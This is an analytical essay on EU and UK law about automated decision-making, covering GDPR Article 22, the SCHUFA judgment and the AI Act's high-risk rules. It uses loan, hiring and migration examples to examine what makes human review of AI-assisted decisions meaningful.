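# Can a decision be made by AI and still involve meaningful human intervention?

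## The question and the laws behind it

Automated decision-making means using a computer system to decide something about a person, such as whether to grant a loan, shortlist a job applicant or pay a benefit. Organisations automated such decisions with fixed rules long before they used AI systems, which infer a score or a recommendation from data. Several laws permit automated decisions but also require meaningful human intervention, which roughly means that someone with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome examines the case. The permission and the requirement are in tension, because if a person examined the case and could have changed the result, it is not obvious that the decision was still automated.

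Suppose a woman applies online for a €10,000 bank loan. The bank's AI system uses her income, debts and payment history to give her a score of 38, below the bank's cut-off of 45. The bank could then handle her application in several ways.

In version A, the bank's software sends her a refusal at once, and a staff member will review it if she asks. In version B, the refusal first appears on a loan officer's screen. The officer confirms it within seconds, without opening the file, and the letter goes out. In version C, the officer opens the file, reads it alongside the score, and may lend to her anyway.

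She might receive the same letter in every version. Who refused her?

In version A, the system's output fixed the outcome, and nobody judged the applicant's case before the refusal took effect. This is an AI-generated decision on any ordinary understanding. Version C looks like an AI-supported human decision, in which the officer used the score as one piece of evidence, perhaps a weighty one. Version B is harder to classify. On paper the officer decided, since no letter would have gone out without the click. But the officer would have clicked whatever the file contained, which is usually called rubber-stamping. Version A also becomes harder to classify once the applicant asks for her review. If the reviewer reads everything, thinks hard and upholds the refusal, it is unclear whether the refusal is now the reviewer's or still the system's.

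Under EU data protection law, the bank's duties to the applicant depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved in refusing her loan. If the bank leaves the refusal to its system, it needs a specific legal ground for doing so and usually has to let her appeal to a person. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) explains in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that the bank must also tell her that it decides automatically and give her meaningful information about the logic involved. If an employee refuses the loan on an AI system's recommendation, these special rules on automated decisions do not apply, provided the employee is not rubber-stamping the recommendation. The rest of data protection law still covers her.

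So the applicant in version C has no special right to a second look after a person has looked at her file, while the applicant in version A, whose file no person has seen, may demand human intervention. The bank in version B has an obvious reason to say that its officer decided, because if the law accepted that, the bank could avoid the rule by having an employee spend a few seconds on the file.

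### Article 22 of the GDPR

The relevant rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Here the controller is the bank, no matter who built the scoring system.

Paragraph 1 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, the automated evaluation of personal traits such as reliability or economic situation. The right applies only if there is a decision, automated processing is its sole basis, and its effect is serious enough.

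A loan refusal is serious enough to count. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016), gives "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example. Version A is therefore very close to a case the drafters had in mind. Whether Article 22 covers versions B and C depends on the word "solely", which the article does not define. The UK's own GDPR now defines it in the part headed *Automated individual decision-making*, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. In the EU, the question has been left to regulators and courts. Most prominently, the Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

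The phrase "right not to be subject" is ambiguous. It could mean that the bank may make an automated decision until the applicant objects, or that the bank may not make one in the first place. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, lawyers generally assume the stricter reading, an in-principle prohibition. Under that reading, the bank is bound even if the applicant has never heard of Article 22, which matters a good deal when she has seen only a web page.

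Paragraph 2 lifts the prohibition in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into, or performing, a contract between the person and the controller.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and also lays down suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The bank in version A would probably rely on the contract or on consent, and both have conditions. To rely on the contract, the bank would have to show that automating the decision is necessary, not just convenient. That would be harder if its competitors still have staff assess such loans.

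Paragraph 3 requires a controller that relies on contract or consent to take suitable measures to protect the person, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. In version A, the bank tries to meet this duty by offering a review on request. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives almost the same example, in which a bank that refuses loans automatically through its website could let customers phone and have a person reconsider.

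Paragraph 3 does not apply to decisions authorised by law. For those, paragraph 2 requires only that the authorising law contain suitable safeguards. A parliament that lets a tax office issue assessments automatically must therefore write its own protections, but Article 22 does not expressly require them to include a human reviewer. Summaries of the rule tend to blur this distinction. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a public guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, covers the exceptions together and says that the safeguards "may include" a right to human intervention. That is accurate for decisions authorised by law but too weak for those based on contract or consent, where the right is compulsory.

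The last paragraph restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Even where an exception applies, the controller may base the decision on such data only if the person has given explicit consent or a substantial public interest is laid down in law, and only if suitable safeguards are in place.

Human involvement therefore matters at two points in Article 22. Under paragraph 1, a decision falls outside the rule if a person takes a real part in making it. Under paragraph 3, a person steps in because the decision falls inside the rule. The officer in version C and the reviewer in version A might do the same work, reading the same file and payslips with the same power to lend. But the officer acts before the refusal, while the reviewer acts after it and only at the applicant's request.

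### How the human came into the rule

Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, traced the rule to the French data protection law of January 1978. The final text of the bill, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), bars courts from basing any decision that involves an assessment of human conduct on an automated process that defines the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions may draw on such a process, but not as their only basis.

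The French bill barred judges from basing a decision on a machine-made profile at all, however carefully they had also studied the file, but it let civil servants and bank managers use one as long as something else went into the decision. Later European versions kept the milder rule and extended it, and whether it applies has since depended on the word "only" or "solely". The bill also gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

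By Bygrave's count, less than a handful of countries, including Portugal and Spain, had such a rule before the EU adopted one. The European Commission put a version into its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive and revised it in 1992. According to the reasons Bygrave quotes, the Commission wanted in 1990 to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. It feared that powerful institutions would otherwise base decisions solely on a person's "data shadow". This concern applies to version A, where the applicant faces a system and nobody hears her.

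By 1992 the Commission had also begun to worry about the human decision-makers. It wrote that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and so abdicate responsibility. This describes version B better than version A, because someone is present but does not judge. From early on, then, the case for keeping humans in these decisions rested partly on a suspicion that they would defer to the machine, which gives little support to the idea that any human involvement is enough.

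The Commission also discussed lending. A bank could approve loans on an automatic assessment alone, but after a negative score it would have to protect the applicant's interests, for example by delaying its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. Under that arrangement, a person would review the case before the refusal rather than after it, as in Version A.

The rule became law as Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. It covered decisions with legal or significant effects that were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as creditworthiness, performance at work or conduct. Bygrave thought it would cover a refusal based on an automated analysis of payment history, but not a cash machine's refusal to pay out on an empty account, since the machine evaluates nothing about the customer's character.

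Bygrave also saw that "solely" could not be taken in its strictest sense, because people write the programs and so no decision would ever be solely automated. For Bygrave, the sensible reading was that a decision is solely automated if nobody actively exercises any real influence on the outcome, even if the organisation formally attributes the decision to a member of staff. Version B would count as automated under this reading.

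Article 15 did little in practice, and in 2018 Zuiderveen Borgesius called it a dead letter. It directed states to grant a right, so national legislators could let automated decisions proceed until someone objected. Norway did so, while Belgium enacted a prohibition. Even when an objection succeeded, the controller only had to review the criteria behind the decision critically, not change them. Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because it failed if any one of its conditions was not met.

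The GDPR replaced the Directive and changed the rule in three ways that matter for the loan. Article 22 no longer requires, on its face, that the processing evaluate personal aspects. It also adds explicit consent as an exception and includes human intervention as a safeguard. The contract exception in Article 15 of the Directive had given only one example of a safeguard, arrangements that let people put their point of view. The express right to have a human intervene in a solely automated decision is therefore a fairly recent addition to a rule that dates from the 1970s.

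The rule may change again. The Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider package of amendments. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) reported that a compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change to the article's structure.

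### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk, whereas the GDPR rule applies to decisions about people. The Act bans some practices outright, imposes transparency duties on certain systems, and keeps its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring and hiring. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, or on the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Article 3*, its online text of the Act's definitions, defines both roles and lists "decisions" among the outputs that an AI system can generate, along with predictions and recommendations. A software firm that sells the scoring tool is the provider, and the bank is the deployer as well as the controller under the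 GDPR. A bank that built the tool for its own use would be both provider and deployer. Because the Act applies to the system, the scoring tool is high-risk in versions A, B and C alike. The duty in Article 14 to design the tool so that people can oversee it in use also applies in all three versions, whether or not an officer read the file.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them when it amended the Act in July 2026. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will supervise and assess compliance.

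Both laws recognize that a machine can make a decision about a person, and both provide for a human who can intervene. Can an AI system make a decision that still involves meaningful human intervention, or does meaningful intervention make the decision a human one?

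## What makes a decision an AI decision

Someone who says "the computer refused my loan" is combining an output, a decision and an attribution. The output is what the AI system produces, such as a score, a ranking or a draft. The decision is the act that changes someone's position, here the refusal of a €10,000 loan. Attribution determines which person or body legally made the decision and must answer for it.

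In versions A, B and C of the loan, the output is the score of 38, the decision is the refusal, and the law attributes the refusal to the bank. Because the attribution is the same in all three, it cannot show whether an AI system made the decision. The versions differ in what happens between the score and the refusal.

The AI Act lists "decisions" among the outputs of AI systems, which makes the organisation's role harder to see. A system can output the word "refuse", but the word changes nobody's position until an organisation has arranged for it to take effect. People make that arrangement, usually months earlier and for all applicants at once. Every AI-generated decision therefore depends on people, but none of them judged the particular applicant's case.

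In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, the legal scholar Palmiotto (2024) distinguishes between the human's role in relation to the outcome and their role in relation to the system's output. An official may have full authority over the outcome but have seen only what the software showed them. The two roles can also belong to different organisations, as they did in the EU's leading case.

### The SCHUFA judgment

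SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about consumers' creditworthiness. It calculates a score, which is the probability that a person will do something such as repay a loan. The calculation assumes that people behave like others who share their characteristics. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman known in the case as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors behind the score or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

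OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. After the commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) whether the automated calculation of a score is already a decision "based solely on automated processing" if a lender receives the score and "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract with the person.

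The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The GDPR does not define "decision", but recital 71 says that a decision "may include a measure", and the Court found the concept broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question referred to the Court already described the score as automated. The Court found that the score significantly affects the person because, according to the Wiesbaden court's findings, an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases".

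The Court treated the score itself as the decision, and no human was involved in producing it. The Court did not examine whether a bank employee had taken part in the later refusal. The bank's behaviour mattered only as proof that the score had serious effects. The score counted as SCHUFA's decision because of what another organisation regularly did with it.

The Court reasoned mainly that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal could count as the decision. OQ could then ask the bank for meaningful information about the logic involved, but a bank generally does not have that information about a score another company calculated. SCHUFA has it, but would not have to give it to her, because it would have made no automated decision. The rest of Article 22 would not apply to the scoring either, even though the scoring was automated and largely determined the refusal. The Court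 saw a risk that companies would get round the article by having one company calculate the score and another make the formal decision.

In the same judgment, the Court confirmed the stricter reading of Article 22(1), as a prohibition in principle. Drawing on recital 71, it held that a national law authorising automated decisions must give people at least the rights that Article 22(3) requires for decisions based on contract or consent. These include the right to human intervention, so it is no longer safe to treat human intervention as optional for decisions authorised by law.

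SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court thought the only possible basis in national law was section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, but doubted that it was sufficient because it regulates the use of scores, not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but noted that SCHUFA would be breaching the prohibition without a valid basis. The German government first tried to repair the law in February 2024 with a bill that would have added a new section on scoring, but the bill lapsed when the Bundestag's term ended early in 2025. The CJEU returned to credit assessment in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. That ruling dealt with what a company must explain to the person, not how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as an automated decision.

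A lender that refuses almost all applicants with low scores clearly "draws strongly" on the score, but the judgment does not settle whether one that refuses 70% of them does. "Draws strongly" is the phrase in the ruling, while the reasoning requires the score to play a "determining role", which need not mean the same. A lender might draw strongly on a score and still let a permanent job contract determine the result. According to a 2023 analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog, it is less clear that a score is a decision at all than that the other conditions are met, and the Court relied on the referring court's description of lenders on this point. Palmiotto considers the case clear-cut on its facts, because the evidence showed that the bank had no real discretion, but expects the "determining role" test to be harder to apply elsewhere.

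The test is awkward for the scoring company too, because the same score might be a decision at a bank that refuses applications automatically but only information at a bank whose officers read the files. The company would have to know how each customer uses its scores before it could tell whether it needed a legal ground to calculate them.

The judgment also leaves open whether a human at the lender changes the answer. If the bank in version B had bought its score from an agency, the officer's quick click would make no difference, because the bank would still be refusing nearly everyone with a low score. Version C is harder. Its officer might read every file carefully and still refuse 95% of low-scoring applicants, because the files mostly confirm the scores. That refusal rate would suggest that the bank draws strongly on the score, but it is better treated as evidence of reliance than as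 its definition, since agreeing with a score that is usually right does not show that the officer would follow one that is wrong. A court would have to look at how the officer works to find out.

It is also unclear how far the judgment applies when a bank calculates its own scores. The Court stressed that its case involved three parties. A bank that scores its own customers holds the information OQ could not get, so the gap that worried the Court is much smaller.

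### Material influence under the AI Act

The AI Act uses a much lower threshold. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, and a system that its provider intends for one of these uses is normally high-risk. Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decision-making. Recital 53 explains that such a system does not affect the substance of a decision, and therefore its outcome, "whether human or automated". The test therefore still applies when there is a person at the end of the process.

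The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) go through the four conditions for the exemption. The system has to meet only one of them, but the Commission wants each read narrowly:

- **A narrow procedural task.** The system might turn free text into structured data, sort documents into fixed categories or find duplicates. Scoring or ranking material, or marking it "useful" or "less useful", goes further than that.
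- **Improving finished human work.** The system may polish or check what a person has completed, for example by flagging contradictions, but it may not produce a materially different result.
- **Detecting patterns in earlier decisions.** A school might use a system to find oddities in a teacher's past grading. The system must not replace or influence the completed assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter.
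- **A preparatory task.** Indexing and searching files qualify, and so does giving an official general references to the law. A recommendation on the particular case does not.

None of these conditions exempts a listed system that profiles people, because such a system is always high-risk. The bank's scoring tool evaluates an applicant's economic situation and reliability, which is profiling, so its provider could not use the exemption even if every bank promised to have an officer read every file.

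According to the European Commission, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement. That requirement may count only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. The Commission's examples show how fine the distinction can be. A chatbot that answers a benefits officer's legal questions about a particular claim is high-risk, even though the officer makes the final decision and remains responsible for it. A tool that summarises medical reports for the officer is exempt, on the basis that the officer must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The second example is not very convincing, because a summary that omits a diagnosis can change the outcome just as bad legal advice can, and an officer who has to go back to the reports anyway gains little from the summary.

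The guidelines also deal with a manoeuvre much like the one in SCHUFA. A developer might split a system into modules that each look harmless. If their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, the Commission treats the modules as one system.

Providers make the first assessment. They must document it before putting the system on the market, and they must register the system in an EU database. Authorities can later reclassify the system and impose penalties. The Commission put the draft guidelines out for consultation until July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, and only the CJEU can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

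The exemption came from the member states. Under the Commission's original 2021 proposal, every listed system was automatically high-risk. In October 2022 the Czech presidency circulated a compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which would have exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to the action or decision. The recital described such output as having only negligible or minor relevance, and gave translation for information and document management as examples. It added that profiling would not typically be accessory. The European Parliament preferred a test of whether a listed system posed a significant risk of harm. The final article combines the two ideas and makes the Council's remark about profiling a fixed rule.

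Palmiotto objects that the final wording seems to assume that fundamental rights are safe as long as AI does not have a prevalent role in a decision. The objection has force if "materially influence" is read narrowly, but less under the Commission's reading, which covers even tools that only rank claims by priority.

The scoring tool therefore stays high-risk even in version C, where the refusal itself falls outside Article 22. The provider classifies the tool by its intended purpose before anyone uses it, but whether Article 22 applies depends on what the bank then does with the output.

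### Palmiotto's taxonomy

Derya Ozkul used questionnaires, interviews with officials and freedom of information requests to map automated systems in European migration and asylum offices. Ozkul found that most public bodies that use such systems leave some part of the decision to officials. Palmiotto drew on this material to classify the systems by the function of their outputs.

Solely automated decisions turned out to be rare, and all were favourable. Norway's immigration directorate automated approvals of some residence and citizenship applications and left the rest to caseworkers. The EU designed ETIAS, its travel authorisation scheme for visitors who need no visa, the same way. The system issues the authorisation if the checks find nothing, and a national official decides if they produce a hit. Palmiotto argues that Article 22 of the GDPR also covers favourable decisions, because the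 parallel EU rule for law enforcement specifies "adverse" legal effects and the GDPR does not.

In automated triage, the output determines who handles a case or how closely they look at it. After Brexit, the UK received more than 7.2 million applications from European residents who wanted to stay, and it used software to send the more complex ones to more senior caseworkers. From 2015 to 2020, the Home Office also ran a visa tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials examined some groups more closely than others. When campaigners went to court, the Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Applicants of certain nationalities nevertheless waited longer and were more likely to be refused. The Home Office dropped the tool before the court heard the case.

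In automated suspicion, a system selects people for investigation. Since 2019 the Home Office has used a system to look for sham marriages by rating couples who plan to marry as red or green. A high-risk rating could lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to seventy days.

The last category is automated evidence, where an official uses the output to prove a fact. Canada's refugee authority took away the status of two sisters who had fled Somalia, Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, after a facial recognition comparison of photos suggested they were Kenyans who had entered under other names. A court later found the decision unreasonable and procedurally unfair. German asylum officials use software that estimates a speaker's dialect, for example 60% Levantine Arabic and 20% Gulf Arabic, and puts the result in the applicant's file.

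The taxonomy is useful in practice because it points to older law that applies even when Article 22 does not. If a system generates suspicion, the suspicion must still be reasonable and concern the individual. If it generates evidence, the person must be able to see and answer it.

The taxonomy doesn't measure how much the output controls the decision. It puts an official who uses the dialect estimate as one piece of evidence among many under the same heading as one who rejects everyone with the wrong percentage, although the second has let the software decide. The categories also overlap. A risk rating that first marked a couple as suspicious can later serve as evidence, because the Home Office keeps it for a later application for permanent residence.

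### A shortlist, a risk flag and a drafted letter

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a job. An AI tool ranks them and shows a recruiter the top 20, and the recruiter reads those carefully and invites six people to an interview. All 20 of these applicants, including the 14 the recruiter turns down, receive an AI-supported human decision. Nobody looks at the other 380 applications, so the ranking determines their outcome and those rejections are AI-generated decisions. The employer has therefore made both kinds of decision with a single use of the tool.

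The recruiter could have opened the other files, but that is not the same as judging them. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what Article 22 covers, which fits the position of the 380 well, even if it does not fit the hiring process as a whole. The European Commission treats ranking tools of this kind as high-risk although recruiters may override them, because the rankings are a primary input to the choice. It also gives the example of a background check that labels applicants "high risk", so that an employer may exclude them before anyone reviews their files.

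It is easy to overlook these decisions because they involve no separate act of rejection. The applicants just never hear back.

The risk flag involves two decisions that people tend to treat as one. Suppose a benefits office uses software to flag claims that look fraudulent, and an official investigates each flagged claim. The official decides whether the claimant committed fraud, but if the office opens a case on every flag, the software has already decided whether to investigate. The European Commission classes such a tool as high-risk because a flag can bring scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

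Palmiotto holds that automated suspicion is not a decision under Article 22, since an official chooses whether to act, "at least formally". That is right about the finding of fraud but less convincing about the investigation. If officials follow up almost every flag, the reasoning in SCHUFA seems to apply, and the remaining issue is how badly the investigation affects the person. A second look at some paperwork probably does not affect someone significantly, but that is much harder to say of two months without benefits or a search of a couple's home by officials. The CJEU has gone further in security cases. Palmiotto reports that in *La Quadrature du Net*, which concerned automated analysis of phone and internet data for links to terrorism, the court required individual re-examination by non-automated means before authorities take any measure against anyone the analysis picked out.

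Legal attribution is most misleading when a language model drafts the decision letter. When a housing official signs a refusal written by a model, the law attributes the refusal to the authority, however the letter was produced. If the official studied the application and decided to refuse it before asking for a draft, the decision was human and the model supplied the wording. If the model read the file and produced a refusal with reasons, its draft amounted to a recommendation on the case, so on the Commission's reading its task was not preparatory. Whether the refusal was then AI-generated depends on what the official did before signing. If the official went back to the application, the refusal was a human decision with AI support, but an official who only checked that the letter read well did the same as the loan officer in version B.

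Some decisions are mixed, and these may become common. The official refuses the application because a document is missing, and the model adds a sentence to the letter saying that the applicant's income is too high. The official signs it without noticing. A person decided to refuse, but no person considered the second reason, and the applicant may spend an appeal arguing against it.

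## What makes human intervention meaningful

The housing official who signs a letter without noticing the false reason in it had the power to change the letter, and probably the skill and time. The loan officer in version B may be in the same position. So the power to intervene is not enough. The GDPR defines neither "solely" nor "human intervention", and most of the detail on what counts as intervention has come from data protection authorities.

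In joint guidelines on automated decisions agreed in 2018, the European authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The person overseeing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply machine-made profiles without any actual influence on the result, the authorities still treat the decision as solely automated.

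The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, built on those guidelines in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document made up largely of workplace examples and questions for organisations to ask themselves. The final guidance followed in July 2025, according to the regulator's press release *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The guidance covers the kind of involvement that takes a decision outside Article 22. In the consultation version, the regulator added that the same elements matter when a person asks for human intervention after an automated decision.

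The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, published *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) as a technical paper on human oversight and expressly not as legal interpretation. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026 to explain the country's new statute. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to the law firm Freeths' notice *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, and the guidance was still a draft in June. It has separate chapters on what makes a decision "solely" automated and on the human intervention that people can request afterwards, the same two points at which a human appears in Article 22.

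The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, explains that the committee wants a reviewer informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee can only make recommendations, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's two-month deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

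Together, these documents give six elements of meaningful human intervention: authority to change the outcome, competence, access to the relevant information, time, independence from the AI's output, and actual use of that authority. An intervention can fail for lack of any one of them.

### Authority, competence and information

The officer in version C reads the file and may lend, and we can see what makes this intervention meaningful by taking away one thing at a time. Without authority, for example, the officer has only a "confirm" button in the bank's software, and every loan below the cut-off has to go to a risk committee that has never approved one. The officer can still read the file, understand it and disagree with the score of 38, but the applicant is refused anyway, so the reading is pointless.

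The sources agree most on the need for authority. The joint guidelines require it, and the EDPS lists it among four conditions for effective oversight, taken from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers what happens at work as well as formal powers. In one of its examples, monitoring software emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager may have full authority on paper and sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has explained how to correct the system.

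In 2020, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school exam grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

An officer who has the power to lend also needs the competence to judge the application. For example, a self-employed applicant's accounts might show a loss last year because she bought a van. An officer who has only handled salaried customers cannot tell this from a failing business, and refuses the loan even after spending an hour reading everything.

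The Dutch regulator expects a reviewer to be able to make the decision without the algorithm, and to understand the algorithm well enough to know what drives its results and how often it is wrong. When someone has only one of these skills, such as a doctor who knows the disease but not the software, the regulator suggests that a team could share the work. It also cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not adopt the algorithm's results uncritically. This responsibility belongs with the organisation because it decides what training its reviewers receive.

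An officer may also lack only information. Suppose the applicant wrote to tell the bank that her two missed payments were part of a dispute with a phone company, which she later won. The bank's software stores the letter but does not show it to the officer, who sees the missed payments and reasonably refuses her application.

Under the joint guidelines, the reviewer should consider all the relevant data, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens takes this to include facts that the algorithm never processed. An algorithm might treat a very large amount as a sign of fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person has a protected address. A reviewer who sees only the data the system processed could still notice the misplaced comma, but would probably need to contact someone about the address.

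More information does not always help the reviewer. No one can take in the hundreds or thousands of data points behind some scores, and a risk score of 0.5 means little to a reviewer who doesn't know how it compares with other people's scores. Data protection law also limits what the reviewer may collect. Asking the applicant for more documents can burden her, so the regulator wants training to cover when further inquiry is worthwhile.

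### Time

Suppose the officer has to clear 400 files in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each file, or 63 with an hour of breaks.

The joint guidelines set no minimum time for human review. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens states that there is "no ideal time unit", because the right amount depends on the context. But it also holds that the less time reviewers have, the less meaningful their intervention will be. A decision with milder consequences may need less time. In an example from the EDPS, a reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows a traffic offence.

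On that reasoning, 72 seconds could be enough if the reviewer has one visible fact to check and knows what a mistake would look like. In that time, a loan officer could confirm that a compulsory payslip is missing, or spot that the system had read a monthly income of €3,200 as €32. The same officer could not weigh a self-employed applicant's accounts, debts and letter of explanation, because just reading them would take longer than 72 seconds. That review would not be meaningful, even if the officer were able, independent and had full authority.

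The average time per file can make the bank's review look more or less careful than it is. If 350 of the files are simple and take 40 seconds each, the officer has 14,800 seconds left, or almost five minutes for each of the other 50. That may be a sensible way to work, but it matters who picks the 50. If the officer glances at every file and then picks them, a person has at least decided which cases need thought. If the scoring system marks 350 files as routine and the officer clicks through those, the system has decided whose case gets examined, much as happened with the 380 job applicants below the shortlist.

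Workplace targets can leave reviewers without the time they formally have to check decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices from the differences. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review, partly because management set targets that put volume before accuracy. An organisation that presents its reviewers as a safeguard but measures them by files per hour undermines that safeguard, and its productivity figures would be good evidence of this.

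### Independence from the output

Independence is harder to define. Suppose the officer has plenty of time, training, documents and power, but the file opens with "38 – HIGH RISK" in red. The officer goes through the payslips looking for what is wrong with the applicant, finds an overdraft, and refuses. If the officer had seen the payslips first, the overdraft would have looked ordinary.

Anchoring is people's tendency to hold on to the first piece of information they see and judge later information against it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it, can have the same effect. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore pays attention to screen design, including the colour of a risk score and the order in which facts appear. It suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's result, then comparing their decisions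 with that result. It also suggests mixing in people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers can't assume every file is there for a good reason.

The officer in version C is supposed to use the score, so independence cannot mean ignoring it. A rule that disqualified any reviewer influenced by an AI output would make AI-supported human decisions impossible. Crick's account of the Joint Committee's view allows some influence, because the output must not *simply* have shaped the reviewer's view. A workable test is whether the officer has reasons for the refusal that would still stand if the score turned out to be wrong. "She already owes more than she earns in a year" would pass that test, but "She scored 38" would not.

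The EDPS also asks for "fitting intentions", meaning that a reviewer should be trying to reduce the risks to the people affected and to treat them fairly. In a related example from the Dutch regulator, a company handling insurance claims tells both its algorithm designers and its reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. This instruction is bad for policyholders, but it doesn't make the outcome automated, just as an officer who reads the whole file and refuses out of spite has still made a human decision.

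The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, whereas the Dutch regulator asks mostly about the conditions under which people work and whether they can influence the result. The EDPS's definition suits an organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers improve its decisions overall. It is a poor test for a single refusal, because a careful officer who agrees with a correct score has not improved the decision. The Dutch approach is therefore better for the purposes of Article 22.

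The EDPS also proposes that, where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume as a precaution that the system is operating autonomously and supervise it accordingly. It does not claim that every recommendation system makes automated decisions.

### Using the power, and what override rates prove

The last element, that the reviewer acts on their own conclusion, is easy to overlook because an organisation can provide all the others and still not get it. Suppose the officer reads the file with an open mind, concludes that the applicant should have her loan, and confirms the refusal anyway. Nobody would have objected to an override, but it requires a paragraph of reasons and the officer wants to go home.

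The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says reviewers must be allowed to overrule the algorithm and must do so when necessary. Polish job centres are the usual example of reviewers failing to do this. From 2014 to 2019 they used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Client advisers could change the category but rarely did. The system recorded every change, and a trainer had warned staff that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. The EDPS adds that advisers had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. These offices had problems with authority, competence, time and use all at once, which is probably more typical than the separate failures in the loan officer example.

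We can't tell whether a low override rate reflects rubber-stamping unless we know how often the system errs. Suppose two banks each have an officer review 1,000 automated refusals, and each officer overturns 20, an override rate of 2%. At the first bank, the system was wrong 20 times and the officer found every mistake. At the second, it was wrong 200 times, so at least 180 people were wrongly refused even after review.

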